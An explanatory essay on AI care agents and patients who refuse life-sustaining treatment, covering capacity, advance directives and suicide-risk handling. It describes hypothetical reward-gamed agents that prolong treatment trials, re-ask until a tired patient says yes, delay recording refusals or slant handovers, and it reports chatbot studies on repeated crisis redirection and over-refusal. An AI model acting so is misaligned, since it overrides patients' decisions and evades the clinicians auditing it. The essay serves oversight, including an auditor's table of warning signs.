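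Many clinicians want clearer evidence of capacity when the stakes are higher. This seems reasonable, since a mistaken refusal of a ventilator can't be undone. But it means a patient can be capable of accepting a treatment yet incapable of refusing it, which critics find incoherent. If an agent loses reward when patients refuse treatment, this standard would also give it a respectable argument for demanding more evidence of capacity.

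Doctors miss incapacity more often than they wrongly diagnose it. In a review, Sessums, Zembrzuska and Jackson (2011) estimated that 26% of patients on general medical wards lacked capacity and that doctors recognised this in only 42% of them. Some of the patients they missed were presumably agreeing to treatment they didn't understand. Staff have little reason to question a patient who agrees, so an agent that learned from them might check capacity only when a patient refuses.

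### How long a wish lasts

A capable patient who refuses treatment may later change their mind. Auriemma and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies that asked people about treatment near death more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill people than among healthier older adults, and wishes to forgo treatment were generally more stable than wishes to receive it. An agent trying to catch changes of mind should therefore check again with patients who accepted treatment at least as often as with those who refused it.

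But many of these answers were about imagined situations. Sean Morrison told The ASCO Post's *Is advance care planning of any value* that people can't predict how fear of death, or the hope of living to see some event, will affect them once they are ill. Mrs. K.'s wish to wait for her son is an example. The details of a situation also affect people's choices. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, the workshop study of an AI planning agent, how a scenario was framed influenced participants' decisions about resuscitation in 76% of cases.

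A clinician's question can uncover a patient's wish or alter it. A clinician in *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* recalls an active older woman who said firmly that she "would never want to be on machines". When the clinician asked whether a short time on machines would be worth it if she would probably recover fully, she was no longer sure. She may have been picturing permanent dependence, in which case the question prevented a serious mistake. But it mentioned only the good outcome, and a fairer version would also have asked whether she would accept a short time on machines if she would then have to live in a nursing home.

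Depression complicates the decision to accept a refusal less than one might expect. Ganzini and colleagues (1994) asked older hospital patients with major depression about life-sustaining treatment before and after their depression was treated. Most of those who recovered did not want more treatment than before, but those who had been the most severely depressed and hopeless at the start did. The study was small, but it suggests that a doctor who finds mild depression in Mrs. K. should treat it without setting her refusal aside. If she were severely depressed and hopeless, it would make sense to assess her capacity more carefully and, if her condition allowed, to ask again once her depression had improved.

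### Trying a treatment for a fixed time

Quill and Holloway (2011) recommended a time-limited trial when nobody can tell whether a treatment would give the patient a life she wants. Clinicians and the patient or family agree to try the treatment, define in advance what would count as improvement, and set a date to decide whether to continue.

Mrs. K. might agree to a trial of three dialysis sessions over five days. If she is breathing more easily and is alert enough to talk with her son by Friday noon, she can choose to continue. If not, the dialysis stops. She may also turn down the trial, because it is an offer and she doesn't have to compromise for clinicians to accept her refusal.

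Chang and colleagues (2021) trained intensive-care doctors at three public hospitals in Los Angeles to use such trials, and compared 113 patients before the training with 96 afterwards. The median stay in intensive care fell from 8.7 to 7.4 days, and fewer patients went on a ventilator. Deaths in hospital stayed at 58%, so there was no sign that the shorter stays led to more deaths. But a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes in the hospitals.

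An agent rewarded for days alive would favor these trials whether or not the treatment helps the patient, because five days of dialysis earn more reward than none. It could set a vague goal, such as "some improvement", and propose another five days each Friday. The safeguard is an order that expires at noon unless a clinician renews it after talking to Mrs. K. That conversation has to take place before the order expires, because a lapse over a weekend could be fatal for a patient who wants to continue.

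### An earlier refusal and a contented patient

Asking again doesn't help when the patient can no longer decide and seems to want something different from what they chose earlier. The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She painted the same picture over and over, enjoyed her peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches, and struck Firlik as one of the happiest people he had met. Suppose that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

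Ronald Dworkin, in *Life's Dominion* (1993), thought doctors should follow the directive. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which are a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. Margo can no longer form such convictions, but Dworkin thought her earlier ones still counted and that she was entitled to decide how her life should end. Otherwise, he argued, nobody could protect themselves against a last stage of life they would have found degrading.

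Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that this sacrifices the interests of the present patient to those of the person she used to be. Many people don't plan their lives around a theme, and people who write directives often know little about living with dementia. *Development of a Dementia-Focused End-of-Life Planning Tool* describes the task as planning for a "future unknown self". If Margo is comfortable and enjoys her days, Dresser would treat the pneumonia.

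English law can give weight to both an advance refusal and the person's later behaviour. Under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance refusal is invalid if the person has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it, and the Act doesn't specify whether the person must still have had capacity at the time. Happily accepting pills every day might be inconsistent with an advance refusal of antibiotics, but asking for another sandwich probably isn't.

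In choosing an agent's reward, developers would settle this dispute for it, perhaps without noticing. An agent scored on daily wellbeing would treat Margo, because each of her days might earn an 8, while one scored on agreement with recorded wishes would let her die. Neither would have considered the other side's argument, so an agent should pass this decision to people. Margo's case doesn't apply to Mrs. K., who still holds the view she expresses.

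### Suicide prevention and refusals of treatment

A model trained to prevent suicide might object to Mrs. K.'s refusal even if nobody rewarded it for her survival. A patient declining dialysis and a person in crisis could both say, "I've had enough and I'm ready to go."

Clinicians can also find the two hard to separate. In *King's College Hospital v C* (2015), a woman had damaged her kidneys with an overdose and then refused the dialysis that would probably have saved her. Psychiatrists disagreed about her capacity. The judge ruled that the hospital had not shown she lacked capacity, and she died. So a recent suicide attempt does not by itself invalidate a refusal. But it is a very good reason to check the patient's capacity, and an agent that recorded this woman's refusal without alerting anyone would have failed her.

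No published study appears to have tested whether models mistake refusals of treatment for suicidal crises, but developers' documents suggest that models might. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* explains that the company uses reinforcement learning to reward its model, Claude, for appropriate answers about suicide and self-harm. A separate classifier scans conversations on its consumer site and triggers a banner with crisis contacts. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with clear risk and in 86% of longer conversations. It declined only 0.075% of harmless requests, but Anthropic's example of a harmless request is a question about suicide prevention research, which sounds much less like a crisis than Mrs. K. does.

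Anthropic's *Protocol for Addressing Expressions of Suicidal Ideation, Suicide, and Self-Harm Risk* also contains no exception for patients who decline treatment. Elsewhere, Anthropic says Claude should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". It is unclear how Claude would reconcile the two for a dying patient.

Suppose 100 patients say they want to stop dialysis and let go, and ten of them have a depression that treatment would lift. A classifier that reacts to those words would flag nine of those ten and 81 of the other 90. Only nine of the 90 flagged patients would have treatable depression, the same 10% share as in the original group.

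The closest experiment concerns people who refuse crisis help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused outside help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. Every chatbot recommended outside help at the start, but the average number of refusals before it stopped ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

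| Chatbot | Still recommending help after ten refusals | Recommended it again after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked what was stopping the user | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 1.6% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 12.2% | 79.9% |
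| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

In a suicidal crisis, some persistence is probably right, though Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how much. For Mrs. K., the same persistence would be harassment. Judging by the table, if a model treated her refusal as a crisis, some systems would refer her to a helpline ten times in a row, while others would drop the helpline but ask in every reply whether she was safe. Sounding calm might not convince the model otherwise, because one of the scripted users who intended to die also said they were "at peace" with it. Chatbots also returned to the subject later in 68% of conversations where the user disclosed intent, against 40% where the user expressed a passive wish to be dead, so a model that misread Mrs. K. might raise it again while she was trying to talk about her son.

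The chatbots also rarely asked what stood in the way of getting outside help, doing so in 2% of the 8,818 replies that urged it. The clinicians' guide, by contrast, starts with the patient's reasons for not wanting to talk. However, the chatbots ran without a hospital's instructions, which could change a care agent's behaviour a great deal.

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions of that kind on eight models, using social media posts about suicide and self-harm. Some of the smaller models often declined to engage, including Phi-4-mini, which declined with 21 to 28% of posts. Telling the models what kind of post they were reading made them engage more but did not reliably make their answers safer. A protocol written with clinicians, with separate instructions for each of three levels of concern, reduced both refusals to engage and risky answers. This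 suggests that a label such as "patient has declined dialysis" may not be enough for a care agent, and that developers should write out what the agent should do next.

Making models less sensitive to talk of death would be a poor solution. *Between Help and Harm* found that models still miss indirect signs of a real crisis and sometimes give harmful information. But *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) argues that safety-trained models disrupt psychotherapy by protecting patients from distress they need to face in therapy. Conversations about dying also require some tolerance of distress.

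Refusals of food and drink are even harder to judge. Most dying people lose their appetite, and pressing them to eat does little good. A few patients stop eating and drinking in order to die sooner, and clinicians disagree about whether that is suicide. In a survey of Oregon hospice nurses by Ganzini and colleagues (2003), a third of the nurses had recently cared for such a patient. The nurses reported that 85% of these patients died within 15 days and rated most of the deaths as peaceful. A model could not distinguish either situation from an eating disorder using only the words "I've stopped eating." It would also need the diagnosis and input from a clinician who had spoken to the patient.

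Researchers could adapt Nepal and colleagues' script with little effort. The simulated patient would refuse dialysis instead of a helpline, and the chart would show either a recent capacity assessment or a recent overdose. A good agent would accept the refusal after one check if the chart showed the assessment, and urgently call a clinician if it showed the overdose. An agent that treated both cases alike would be reacting only to the patient's words. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the research group Transluce plans to release its own tools for testing chatbots on suicide risk by the end of the year, which could make such tests easier to build.

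### Signs that checking has become resistance

An auditor can't see why an agent questions a refusal, but can count what it does.

| What to count | Fits honest checking | Suggests resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges after a refusal | One check, and another only if something changes | The same argument again, with no new facts |
| Questions after "yes" and after "no" | Similar when the stakes are similar | Many after "no", few after "yes" |
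| Time until the wish is in the record | Minutes, with a note if a check is pending | Hours or days, or far longer than for a "yes" |
| Handover to a person | Prompt, in the patient's own words | Late, or with a summary that argues for treatment |

Repeatedly challenging a refusal can change the outcome even if it doesn't persuade the patient. Suppose Mrs. K. is firm on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth she is so tired that she says yes to whoever asks. An agent that asks once has a 10% chance of hearing yes. If it asks every day for a week and stops at the first yes, the chance is 52% (1 − 0.9⁷), assuming the bad days fall at random. If it had to confirm a yes the next day, the chance of getting two in a row that week would be about 5%. New test results, a new symptom or a question from Mrs. K. would justify returning to the subject, but the passing of another day would not.

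A patient's refusal of a ventilator deserves more care than her consent to a blood test, because more is at stake. To check whether an agent treats "yes" and "no" differently, it is fairer to compare the refusal with consent to an operation that might well kill her. If the agent asks five questions before accepting the refusal and none before accepting consent to the operation, the stakes don't explain the difference.

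A delay in recording a refusal is the easiest sign to interpret. An agent can write "says she does not want dialysis, capacity check pending" within seconds, so there is no clinical reason to wait. At Newark, the Jurtschenko family waited weeks for a DNR order.

A handover can also become a form of pressure. An agent could send Mrs. K. a kidney specialist, then a second one, then a chaplain, until someone changed her mind. The auditor should count how many people the agent involves after each answer, and check whether it stops once one of them confirms that she understands.

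An auditor using only these counts would miss an agent that avoids raising the option of refusal. An agent that never mentions that dialysis is optional will have few refusals to handle and may handle them perfectly, so the auditor also needs to know how many patients heard that they could refuse. Developers should also be wary of turning the counts into rewards, because an agent trained to challenge a refusal only once would have an incentive to make that challenge as forceful as possible.

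The counts should also be compared with a human baseline. Most surgeons in the national survey described earlier said they would not honour a request to withdraw life support a week after an operation, so an agent could press patients less than those surgeons would and still press them too much.
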